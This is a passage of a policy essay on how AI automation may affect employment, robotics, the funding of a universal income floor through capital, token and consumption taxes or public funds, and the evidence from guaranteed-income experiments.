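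*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) instead assumes that machines can never do some essential physical task. Moravec's paradox is the observation, associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, that things people find easy, such as seeing, can be very hard for machines. If physical work accounts for 30 per cent of the value of output in this model, workers keep 30 per cent of national income, however large the economy becomes. They would lose this protection once robots learned the task, even if that took 15 years.

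*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth will depend on how much AI output people can verify, because unverified work can look useful while damaging the economy. People would therefore move into deciding what AI should do, checking the results and accepting legal liability. Many current office jobs fit this description, but AI can also do some of the checking. Like the employees in Laine's scenario, a person could end up signing off work she can no longer judge, which would leave her with a salary but little control.

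People may also prefer that humans do certain jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and cite priests and judges. Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive a large difference in quality, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. Governments could also protect jobs by slowing automation. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a government that wants the fastest possible wage growth begins to hold automation back after year 14. Wages keep rising, but the country eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

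The arguments about physical work and checking are convincing for the next several years. But they don't show that work will last indefinitely unless there is some valuable task that machines will never be able to do, and recent progress in AI gives little reason to count on that.

### The labour market in late 2026

American employment figures do not yet show machines replacing workers on a large scale. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) covers the official release of 4 December, which showed that payrolls fell by 6,000 in November. Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0 per cent because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) puts the number of unemployed people at 6.9 million, down from 7.8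 million a year earlier. The labour force and the number of unemployed people fell by about the same amount, so the number of people with jobs can hardly have changed.

Economists disagree about whether this is good news. One of those Rainey quotes calls the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, stresses that job growth averaged only 47,000 a month over the last three months. Hourly pay rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so workers could buy less with an hour's wages. An ageing population and lower immigration, rather than AI, could explain much of the slow job growth. Monthly figures also fluctuate and can be revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put October's gain at 165,000, which the bureau later cut by 21,000.

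Office employment looks weaker than total employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports researchers' estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that firms are failing to hire people, rather than laying them off. They warn that higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the shortfall. The estimate also assumes that white-collar jobs would have kept growing as they did before 2020, which is uncertain.

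Any effect of AI on employment should appear first among young workers, because firms can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone and because beginners do many routine tasks. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations, employment was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, and the gap had widened through mid-2026.

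Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in a national household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education, and compared their unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. The months need to match because unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer. They also checked whether unemployment had risen more for this group than for older graduates or young people without degrees, which helps to separate a problem specific to new graduates from a general slowdown.

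Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase on any of these comparisons. Official unemployment figures leave out graduates who have given up looking for work, so they also counted people who wanted a job but were not searching. This added nearly two points to the unemployment rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026. They found some evidence, however, that unemployment was linked to whether an occupation allows remote work. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming also favours remote work as the explanation, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT was released.

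The two studies of young workers can both be right. If a graduate can't find a programming job and manages a shop instead, employment falls in an exposed occupation but unemployment doesn't rise. A survey may also miss a modest effect in such a narrow group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result seems to be real evidence of a change in certain occupations, though remote work may account for some of it. A review of the evidence by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, similarly concludes that AI has probably had a small effect on total employment so far and may be partly responsible for graduates' difficulties.

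AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own, can often complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. But much of this ability is recent, and Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which firms used AI widely enough to affect graduates. Korinek and Suh describe another cause of delay. Even after a machine can do a task, people keep doing it while firms build the computing capacity and reorganise their work.

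Good employment figures in 2026 are therefore weak evidence about 2030. In the table above, wages are close to their highest just before they fall.

### Robots in factories and on trial

Automating physical work requires building machines, and factories have used them for decades. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in operation worldwide. Most are arms that repeat a few movements in a place designed for them. They weld car bodies well, but they cannot enter an unfamiliar house and repair a boiler.

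Humanoid robots could in principle use the same stairs, doors and tools as people. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, and the manufacturers planned to make many more in 2026. These robots do less work than the shipment figure suggests, because laboratories buy them for research and companies buy them to collect training data or entertain visitors. Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Tesla's humanoids were not yet doing a material amount of work in its factories.

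In one of the better-documented trials, at a BMW plant in South Carolina, the robot company Figure reported in 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over about 1,250 hours. That is less than a full-time employee works in a year, and the job was a single repetitive task. The forearm broke down more often than any other part because it packs the motors and wiring for a dexterous hand into a small space. Robot hands also lack good sensors, so most robots get far less information from touch than a person, who feels a screw slipping and adjusts her grip without thinking.

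Battery life is another limit. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, advertises about two hours per battery for its small G1 humanoid, so a full shift would require several battery changes. The G1 went on sale in 2024 for $16,000. Suppose a more capable robot costs $100,000 and works 4,000 hours a year for three years. It would cost about $8 an hour before repairs, electricity and supervision. If it works at a third of a person's speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost about $25, which is more than many warehouse workers earn. Better hands that let the robot work faster could therefore lower the cost of robot labour more than a cheaper body would.

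### How long physical work might hold out

Machines will probably take over office work first. A company can copy a successful AI system to a million computers as soon as it has enough computing power, but it must build a million robots one at a time, and then maintain them. American employment figures weakly support this order, with white-collar employment shrinking while the rest of the economy adds jobs. Even in November's poor jobs report, health care added 17,000 jobs and construction 8,000. The rush to build data centres may also be helping construction and manufacturing, so AI could be creating physical jobs while it reduces the need for office staff.

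The boundary between office work and manual work will be untidy. A lawyer has to appear in court, and some warehouse work is easier to automate than some office work. Korinek and Suh expected advances in robotics to threaten manual jobs as well, because the kinds of AI model that write text can also help control robots.

If AI could do most office work by 2030, physical work might follow about three to ten years later, depending on how fast humanoid robot production grows. If shipments doubled every year from their 2025 level, they would approach a million a year in 2031, close to the rate in Laine's scenario, and manufacturers would have built a billion robots by about 2040. If shipments quadrupled every year, manufacturers would reach that total by about 2033. Very few manufactured goods have kept up either rate for so long, though AI could make it easier by helping to design the robots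 and their factories. The gap would be longer if robots' hands remained too clumsy for work such as plumbing.

During this gap, people who do physical work could become much more valuable. Restrepo expects large temporary pay premiums for workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do, especially if the pace of automation depends on progress in software rather than on the supply of computing power. An electrician could refuse a bad contract because the data centre would have no power without her. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser quoted by Irwin and Brown, says more generally that workers can demand better wages and conditions when they have other offers.

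That advantage depends on how quickly others can learn the trade. If a redundant accountant needs five years to qualify as an electrician, existing electricians will do very well in the meantime. If AI can guide him through the work with a headset after a month's training, he will soon compete with them, and wages could fall as they do in Korinek and Suh's burst of automation. Licensing rules and unions could slow this down, which would hurt the accountant.

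The premium would also encourage companies to automate the work that earns it. In Restrepo's model, when computing power is plentiful and machines become able to do the last task a group of workers can do, the group's pay drops suddenly to the cost of the computing that would replace them. The electrician could therefore lose her bargaining power soon after it peaks.

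## Who would pay for an income floor, and how?

An income floor that pays everyone a fifth of average income costs a fifth of national income, however rich or poor the country is. The net transfer between people is much smaller, because most people would both pay for the floor and receive it. For example, if five people have incomes of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200, a 20 per cent tax collects 100, which pays each of them 20. The person in the middle gets back exactly what she paid. The two richest people together lose 30, which is 6 per cent of the group's total income.

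The state still has to collect the full amount. In 2024, Germany had a gross domestic product of about 4.3 trillion euros and about 83.5 million residents. A floor set at a fifth of that output would cost 860 billion euros a year, or roughly 860 euros a month for every resident, including children. German governments at all levels collected about 950 billion euros in taxes that year, excluding social insurance contributions, so new taxes for the floor would nearly double the total. Germany could save some money by ending benefits that the floor replaced. But a single person living on 860 euros a month would be far below the official poverty-risk line of about 1,380 euros, so many people would still need other help.

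### When wages no longer pay the taxes

The table below shows how a government's finances change as the labour share falls from 60 to 10 per cent. National income is 100, and the government spends 30 on everything except the floor. It taxes wages at 40 per cent and gets the rest of its revenue from capital income (profits, dividends, interest and rent). The table leaves out savings on other benefits and any change in people's behaviour.

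| | Labour share 60% | Labour share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | 24 | 4 |
| Capital income available to tax | 40 | 90 |
| Tax rate on capital without a floor | 15% | 29% |
| Tax rate on capital with a floor costing 20 | 65% | 51% |

If the government kept its original rates of 40 and 15 per cent, its revenue would fall from 30 to 17.5, and it could no longer pay for its existing services. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models, describes this problem in its *Economic Policy Framework*. The United States taxes labour more heavily than capital, so a shift of income from workers to owners shrinks the state's share of the economy just as more people need support.

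Raising taxes on wages would not solve the problem. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a formula by economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of output: (1 − α) ÷ [1 + ε(1 − α)], where α is the capital share and ε reflects how strongly taxable wages respond to the tax. If ε is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5 per cent of output to about 9 per cent as the labour share drops from 60 to 10 per cent. Even if taxable wages did not respond at all, a government facing a 10 per cent labour share could raise only 10 per cent of output, half of what the floor costs.

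If wage taxes stay the same, funding the floor requires a lower tax rate on capital after automation than before, because there is much more capital income to tax. But a small group would have to pay most of that tax. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* reports American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything).

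Economic growth could make the floor cheaper relative to national income. If national income doubled and the floor kept the same purchasing power, it would cost 10 per cent of national income, and the tax rate on capital in the last column would fall from 51 to 40 per cent. After four doublings, the floor would cost barely more than 1 per cent, but its recipients would be living on about an eightieth of average income. A floor that kept up with average income would not get cheaper in this way, so a politician who says that growth will pay for the floor should also say whether it will rise with average income.

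### Taxes on capital, land and spending

*Redistributive Policies* favours taxing capital, including chips and robots, because it predicts that hardware will be scarce once AI can do every essential task. Companies could copy the software freely but would still have to build the machines that run it, so the owners of those machines would receive nearly all the income. A tax on that income would therefore keep raising money as automation advanced. But the owners would have good reasons to understate their income or move it abroad, and to lobby for a floor that grew more slowly than their profits.

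International companies can easily avoid taxes on corporate profits. As Irwin and colleagues explain, a company can transfer its software and other intangible assets to an affiliate in a low-tax country and record its profits there. Most countries charge capital gains taxes only when someone sells an asset, so a founder whose shares rise by a billion dollars can put off the tax by keeping them.

Governments could instead charge companies before they build computing hardware or robots. *Redistributive Policies* describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap production of both, auction permits to build them, and distribute the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. This charge would be harder to avoid than a tax on later profits, but governments would have to agree on the caps and monitor factories closely.

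Land cannot move to another country, and data centres need it. However, income from natural resources is less than 5 per cent of national income, so even a tax that took all of it would pay for less than a quarter of the floor. Electricity use is already metered, which makes it easier to tax, but AI companies could reduce what they owe by making their systems more efficient.

Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes while the labour share is falling, because a constant tax on spending does not discourage saving and investment. If people spend 80 per cent of national income, a 25 per cent tax on that spending raises the required 20 per cent of national income. But floor recipients also pay the tax, so a payment of 20 buys goods worth only 16 before tax. The method also stops working if the AI economy puts most of its output into building more machines. If people's spending fell to 20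 per cent of national income, the tax rate would have to be 100 per cent.

### The token tax

Language models process text in small units called tokens, and AI companies usually charge business customers by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on these sales. At a rate of 10 per cent, for example, an AI company would owe the government 10 cents on a $1 bill. The country where the customer uses the AI would collect the tax, even if the data centre was elsewhere.

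The AI company might under-report its tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud company that runs the model to check the count. If the cloud company's records didn't settle the matter, the authorities would charge a standard amount based on average use of similar models, as Norway does when it uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Only this last method would work today. A model can generate hidden reasoning tokens that an outside auditor cannot see, and a company could secretly substitute a cheaper model for an expensive one.

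A business could also download an openly available model and run it on its own computers, leaving no sale to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such users. Companies that did pay the tax might raise their prices, and people who could barely afford AI might stop using it.

Even with perfect enforcement, the token tax could not pay for the floor. A 10 per cent tax would raise a fifth of national income only if spending on tokens were twice national income. If taxable spending on AI came to 5 per cent of national income, the tax would raise 0.5 per cent of national income. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. A bank that replaced its clerks with AI might therefore pay no token tax on the AI that does their work.

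*Redistributive Policies* finds the token tax the least effective option in the long run. It might reduce inequality considerably at first, because so few people own the leading AI companies. But if software becomes abundant while hardware stays scarce, software earns a shrinking share of income, so a tax on it raises less and less. This reasoning probably understates what a real token tax would collect, since the price of a token also covers chips and electricity, and an AI company without serious competitors could keep its prices high. The tax could help fund an income floor during the transition, but it would be a poor choice as the main source of funding.

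### A public fund

A government could also own some of the capital. *Redistributive Policies* calls one version universal basic capital, in which everyone has a right to a share of capital income. It is the only policy in the paper's comparison that directly changes who owns capital. If capital earns 90 per cent of national income, a fund that owned 22 per cent of it would earn enough to pay for the floor. At today's capital share of about 40 per cent, the fund would have to own half.

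However, the fund could not pay out everything it earned. If capital returned 10 per cent a year and the economy grew by 5 per cent, the fund would have to reinvest half its income, directly or through the companies it owned, to keep pace with the economy. It would therefore need 44 per cent of all capital after automation. Building the fund early would be just as hard. In a country whose capital is worth five times its national income, buying half of that capital would cost two and a half years of national income.

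The alternative is to make companies hand over shares. *Redistributive Policies* describes one scheme in which large firms transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which issues equal "supershares" to everyone. Each firm's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, so it could not escape by moving its headquarters. People could not sell their supershares, because otherwise the poorest would soon sell to the richest. Existing shareholders would lose part of what they own and would presumably resist.

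Anthropic proposes expanding the investment accounts that the US federal government has created for newborn children, which can currently hold only index funds. It wants the accounts to hold shares in AI companies and eventually to cover all working-age adults, starting with young adults and workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI. It accepts that the accounts would grow too slowly to replace wages that people lose soon.

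### Capital flight and countries without AI companies

An investor who earns 8 per cent before tax keeps 3.9 per cent under the 51 per cent tax in the table. She would keep 6.4 per cent in a neighbouring country with a 20 per cent tax. If a third of the capital moved there, capital income at home would fall from 90 to 60. To pay the same bills, the government would have to tax the remaining capital income at 77 per cent, and more investors would leave. Existing data centres and factories can't easily move, but their owners can build the next ones elsewhere.

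Countries could prevent this by agreeing on a minimum tax rate, though each would be tempted to undercut the others to attract investment. A country with cheap electricity and few people could benefit greatly from being a tax haven, because even a low tax on foreign-owned data centres would pay for a generous income floor at home.

An income floor is harder to fund in a country that imports its AI. *Redistributive Policies* points out that foreign ownership can make incomes inside a country more equal while making the whole country poorer, because the biggest gains go to people who live elsewhere. Residents lose the same income whether it goes to foreign shareholders or to self-governing AI systems. If machines earned 90 per cent of the income produced in a country and foreigners owned two thirds of the machines, residents would receive only 40 per cent of that income, before any taxes on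 the foreign owners.

The token tax is attractive here because it gives such a country something to tax. Argentina could tax an Argentine customer's tokens even if the model ran in Texas. But if a country's people spent 1 per cent of their income on AI, a 10 per cent tax would raise only 0.1 per cent of national income. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened tariffs when European countries introduced digital services taxes. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, since the European Union regulated data protection and AI despite American opposition.

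Many poor countries would need outside money to fund an income floor, and some would also need a way to deliver it. Anthropic cites an International Labour Organization estimate that only 52 per cent of the world's people have any social protection. A worldwide floor would require rich countries to make large permanent transfers to people who cannot vote in their elections, so it seems much less likely than a floor in a country that hosts the leading AI companies.

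### What leaders proposed in 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first recommends better data on job losses and incentives for employers to keep staff. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, which he treats as uncertain, he thinks much of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He suggests funding a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, but gives no rates or payment levels. He had floated a token tax in an interview with Axios a year earlier, according to the blog post *UBI* (2025).

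Anthropic's framework, published alongside the essay, sorts policies by the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, it recommends the investment accounts and help with changing jobs, and at about 10 per cent it would expand unemployment insurance. For unemployment above historical peaks, it lists a UBI, public funds and several new taxes as possibilities, though the company is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". Its summary page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that Anthropic is willing to help fund the responses it recommends. The company commits $350 million, about a dollar for each American, to research and a fellowship programme, and none of this is income support for people who lose their jobs.

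*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Elon Musk predicting that work will be optional within 20 years, perhaps within 10, and that "there will be universal high income". He adds that nobody will need to save money. In these remarks, he does not explain who would pay, and cheap robots would not settle that question, because somebody would still own them.

Knight reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in a May 2026 interview with *The Atlantic* that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough. Altman used to favour cash, but now favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give citizens a stake in the wealth AI produces. If *Redistributive Policies* is right that hardware will earn most of the income, a share of computing power could be worth a lot. It would matter whether people could sell or rent out their share,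 or only use it to buy services from one company.

American politicians have been vaguer. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), Donald Trump spoke of "giving back something to the public" and predicted that the public would become very rich.

In March, Germany's centre-right digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called basic income part of the solution to disruption in the labour market, although osna.fm also quotes him warning that people can't simply stay at home watching videos. By October he had dropped the term "unconditional basic income" as too loaded but still wanted to examine the idea, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. He also wants to tax the very high revenue from AI, but he would spend the money on retraining and rebuilding the labour market. A country could introduce that tax without creating an income floor. The Social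 Democrats have suggested taxing productivity gains from AI to support social programmes and replace lost payroll taxes, according to a hostile account in Welborn's (2026) *German Socialists Suggest Taxing Productivity Gains Stemming From Using AI*.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz was more cautious than the headlines about him suggested, and stopped well short of supporting a basic income. At the government's digital summit on 2 November, a journalist asked him whether job losses from AI would make one necessary. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) reports that Merz mentioned his long-standing reservations and the many drawbacks, then said that AI would change work so fundamentally that people would have to think about such questions. *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* (Mureithi, 2026) cites a forecast by Andrea Nahles, the head of the Federal Employment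 Agency, that AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years while a similar number of new ones appear.

Almost all of this is still at the discussion stage. No country has permanently introduced a UBI, and Merz and Wildberger have commented on the idea but have not introduced a bill. The American accounts for newborns exist, but they are small, long-term investments that don't help with current living costs.

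### Company leaders as advocates

Critics suspect that technology leaders promote basic income to protect their own position. The ethicist Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon argued in 2025 that the leaders' proposals make their power look generous and inevitable while leaving it intact. If people accept that AI will replace workers and that cash is the remedy, they may argue about the size of the payment and forget to ask who should own the machines or how fast companies should introduce them. Schmalbach's milder complaint, in *Anthropic's AI Jobs Paper*, is that Anthropic's proposals sound responsible and also protect its business interests.

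Company leaders may also want a basic income to create demand for their products. Knight attributes this motive to them, along with a desire for political stability, and quotes former US labor secretary Robert Reich making the point about customers. This is a weak reason for any single company to pay, because most of the money the company gave people would go to other businesses. It would be weaker still if AI companies sold mainly to one another.

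One reply is that a proposal's merits do not depend on its sponsor. An income floor would be worth the same to recipients whether a trade union or a billionaire had campaigned for it, and people who have never owned a technology company have supported basic income for decades. The tax on AI companies that Amodei suggests would also cost his own shareholders money, which weakens the view that such proposals are purely self-serving.

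The reply holds for basic income in general, but sponsors also influence which version a country gets. A company could sincerely support a floor while preferring that consumers pay for it, that it rise only with prices, and that ownership stay as it is. Each of these choices could be worth billions to its shareholders, and none of the leaders' statements settles all three. Their support will be easier to judge when a legislature considers a bill that sets a tax rate.

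## Does a guaranteed income make people freer or more dependent?

Suppose the foreman at Marta's warehouse keeps giving her the worst shifts. If she lives from one paycheck to the next, she can complain, but he knows she can't afford to leave. A guaranteed income would give her more bargaining power even if she never quit, because he would know that she could. Most arguments that a basic income makes people freer concern workers like her, who can withhold their work to get better terms. In an automated economy, the income would have to protect people who can't bargain this way because nobody wants to hire them.

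### The power to say no

*Basic Income: An Anthology of Contemporary Research* (2013) includes essays by Van Parijs, Karl Widerquist and Pettit, who all support a basic income but start from different ideas of freedom.

The philosopher John Rawls suggested that people who surf all day off Malibu should find a way to support themselves. Van Parijs argues that even they should get a guaranteed income. He imagines two people of equal ability, each with half the land. Crazy wants a high income and will work hard for it, while Lazy would rather have free time. Crazy wants more than half the land and Lazy needs less, so Lazy can rent out part of his share and live modestly on the rent. Van Parijs argues that this doesn't exploit Crazy, because neither of them made the land.

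Van Parijs applies the same reasoning to inherited wealth and even to jobs, since anyone who has a good job while others are looking for one holds a scarce asset. A basic income gives everyone an equal share of the value of these assets.

Automation would strengthen this argument. Jobs would lose their value, but land and machines would earn nearly all the income, so there would be more to share. People who object to feeding surfers usually say that surfers live off other people's work, and they could hardly say so if machines did the work. (Owners who had saved up to buy the machines would have a better complaint than owners who had inherited them.)

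The *Oxford Research Encyclopedia*'s article on basic income explains that Van Parijs defends the highest payment a country can sustain, even if it is not enough to live on. Widerquist thinks the payment must cover basic needs, because he defines freedom as the power to refuse to work with or for other people. Someone without property lacks that power because the law has already divided up the resources she might have used to support herself, so she has to serve one owner or another to eat. If the payment covered only half her food, she would still have to work for someone else.

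In *A Republican Right to Basic Income?* (2007), Pettit argues that a worker who cannot afford to leave her job has to put up with her employer's whims, and a wife without money of her own has to put up with her husband's. He argues that both need a basic income as a right, because charity, or a benefit that an official could refuse, would make them dependent on the donor or the official instead.

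Older republican writers tied independence to property. Aristotle, Cicero, Kant and Robespierre all believed that people whose lack of property left their existence insecure were not citizens in their own right, according to openDemocracy. A monthly payment can provide some of the security that property did. But unlike a smallholder, who could eat what she grew, someone who lives on a payment relies on the payer.

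A basic income might also protect people in only one part of their lives. In *Basic Income, Republican Freedom, and Effective Market Power*, Jubb (2008) argues that even if people need a basic income to be free in the labour market, they may remain open to subordination elsewhere. *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* examines what a worker loses if she leaves her job and becomes unemployed. Besides her pay, she might lose her colleagues, her skills and her reputation with future employers, which cash would not replace.

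### Being needed

Under full automation, Marta could turn down every job without affecting any employer. She would have her days to herself but lose her influence over other people. The foreman might have given her better shifts to keep her when he needed her work, but people have little reason to change the terms of an arrangement to keep someone they don't need.

In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, the AI ethicist Bryson (2025) thinks a basic income is dangerous. Some years earlier, she told British parliamentarians that employment is a form of security for both sides. A plumber and her customers are both safer because they depend on her and she depends on their money. If a government pays people and disconnects them from the economy, Bryson argues, it makes them expendable, "at least in the eyes of tyrants". She also suspects, though her argument doesn't need it, that some technologists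 like basic income because they don't think most people's efforts are worth much.

People have leverage when others need their work and they can refuse to do it. Being needed is not enough to make them secure. Slaveholders needed the people they enslaved, but those people were not secure because they could not refuse to work. A basic income makes it easier for workers to refuse, so Widerquist and Pettit have a good case today, while employers still need workers. Once automation removes that need, a larger payment cannot restore it.

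Pensioners are a difficult case for Bryson's argument. Few employers need them, but in most rich democracies their pensions are among the safest payments the state makes. They vote in large numbers and have allies among working people who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, people would still have votes, but they would not have those working allies.

Bryson would rather raise the minimum wage and enforce decent working conditions, so that more people could afford to hire each other. This might well help workers in 2026. But it would not help a translator if a machine could do her work for less than she needs to live on, and a higher minimum wage would give her employer another reason to buy the machine.

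### The cash experiments

Researchers have learned a lot about what people do with a guaranteed income while jobs still exist. The table below describes four experiments and one permanent dividend.

| Place | Recipients | Payment | Length | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | 1,000 adults aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 2,000 similar adults who received $50 a month |
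| Germany | 107 adults aged 21 to 40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month | 3 years | 1,580 similar adults |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month | 2 years, 2017–18 | People on ordinary unemployment benefit |
| Kenya (GiveDirectly) | Every adult in 124 villages | About $22.50 a month | 12 years in 44 villages, 2 years in 80 | 100 villages without payments |
| Eastern Cherokee | All adult members of the tribe | About $3,500 a year on average | Since the 1990s, with no end date | Nearby families outside the tribe |

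A person who receives a guaranteed income might work less without feeling any more in control of her life, or feel in control and never vote. Newspapers often report studies of guaranteed income as though they measured one thing, with recipients either flourishing or becoming idle.

### Working less

Work fell moderately in the largest American trial. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the payments reduced the share of people in work by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. Households earned about 28 cents less for each dollar they received.

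Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or looking for work. They showed more interest in starting businesses, but did not start significantly more of them. The payments made the average spell without a job 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months.

*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no change in employment among recipients in Germany, with a margin of error that rules out a change of more than 5 percentage points. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and about 3 per cent more of them enrolled in training or education. The state lost an estimated 90 euros a month per recipient in taxes and social insurance, though the true loss could be zero.

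The Finnish payment was about the same size as the unemployment benefit it replaced, but recipients did not have to prove they were looking for work and could keep the payment if they found a job. It therefore tested the effect of removing conditions more than the effect of giving people money. *Universal Basic Income* (2019) reports preliminary results showing little change in unemployment. In the second year, recipients worked about six more days than the comparison group, but the government had tightened the rules for ordinary benefits that January, so the cause is unclear.

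Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that GiveDirectly's monthly payments in Kenya had not reduced how much people worked in total after about two years. Many people left poorly paid farm jobs to work for themselves. This is close to what Widerquist hopes for, though it depends on people finding customers for their new shops or livestock.

Campaigners and sceptics can both find support in the smaller American pilots. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counts at least 122 of them between 2017 and 2025. Across the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 per cent of programmes. But that figure counts small and large pilots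 equally and includes studies that did not choose recipients at random.

Pilots that rely entirely on surveys may miss part of the effect on employment. In Vivalt and colleagues' study, the payments reduced employment by 2.3 percentage points according to surveys, but by 6.6 points according to the records that employers filed with the state. Their main estimate of 4.1 points combines the two sources.

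These findings don't show that the money made people less free. Someone who gives up two hours of a job she dislikes has used her real freedom. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that the main benefits of such payments are that people can consume more and have more choice about how they spend their time.

The results are less encouraging for the idea that an income floor gives workers bargaining power, which might be expected to lead to better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about working conditions and found no improvement, and they could rule out a wage increase of more than 58 cents an hour. Bernhard and colleagues expected recipients to change jobs more often, but recipients did not. A fairer test would give the payment to everyone in a workplace, since a warehouse manager has little reason to improve shifts when only one employee in two hundred can afford to leave.

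### Feeling in control

The German trial provides the most direct evidence on personal autonomy. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, repeatedly asked participants how autonomous they felt. Recipients scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the control group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average recipient felt more autonomous than about 63 per cent of the control group.

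The effect is noticeable, but it rests on a single survey question, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Recipients of 43,200 euros might also have given answers to please a charity that campaigns for basic income. Bohmann and colleagues have some good evidence against this. Recipients were no more likely than the control group to support a universal basic income, and their answers about employment matched official records.

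At the end of the trial, the researchers asked recipients to describe in their own words what the money had done. Of those recipients, 72 per cent mentioned financial security, a quarter explicitly mentioned greater freedom of choice, and 8 per cent said the money had made no difference. Susann Fiedler, who helped lead the trial, says in WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026) that simply having the option to leave changes how people experience work, as Pettit would expect.

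Some of the benefits outlasted the payments. In surveys 6 and 18 months after the last payment, the improvement in mental health and well-being was still, on average, 91 per cent as large as during the programme. Bohmann and colleagues attribute this to lasting changes in people's lives, such as better sleep and more time with friends. Savings may have helped too. Recipients saved 447 euros a month more than the control group, or about 16,000 euros over three years. Many therefore finished with property that didn't depend on further payments, which they couldn't have built up from a payment that barely covered the rent.

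In the American trial, well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) also reports large but short-lived improvements in stress and access to food. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the German and American results. Mental health improved by about 0.31 standard deviations in Germany (margin of error roughly ±0.15), while the American researchers could rule out an improvement of more than 0.03.

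Bohmann and colleagues think the main reason is that their German recipients lived alone and controlled the whole payment, whereas American recipients' households had three members on average. The Germans also had health insurance and a stronger safety net, and 94 per cent were working at the start, compared with 58 per cent of the Americans. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which of them mattered. If people benefited from the money partly because they also had the routine, company and status of a job, the German results would be a poor guide to life after full automation.

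People can also feel in control without having control. The German recipients had good reason to feel secure for three years, because the charity had promised the money unconditionally and kept its promise. Their answers are little evidence of how people would feel if the payer could stop the payments, or of whether those feelings would be accurate.

### Taking part in politics

*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* finds that the payments in the American trial had no effect on participants' voting or other political engagement. People with higher incomes vote more, and one popular explanation is that money gives them the time, skills and peace of mind to do so. If that were right, an income floor would strengthen collective self-government. But the trial's estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the usual gap in turnout between richer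 and poorer people would imply. The payments also did not change trust in government, polarisation or support for democracy.

In interviews reported in OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, almost all recipients said the money did not affect their political participation. Those who avoided politics found it too angry, too stressful or too hard to follow. One woman did become more active during the trial, but this was because she had made a politically active friend while volunteering at a health clinic.

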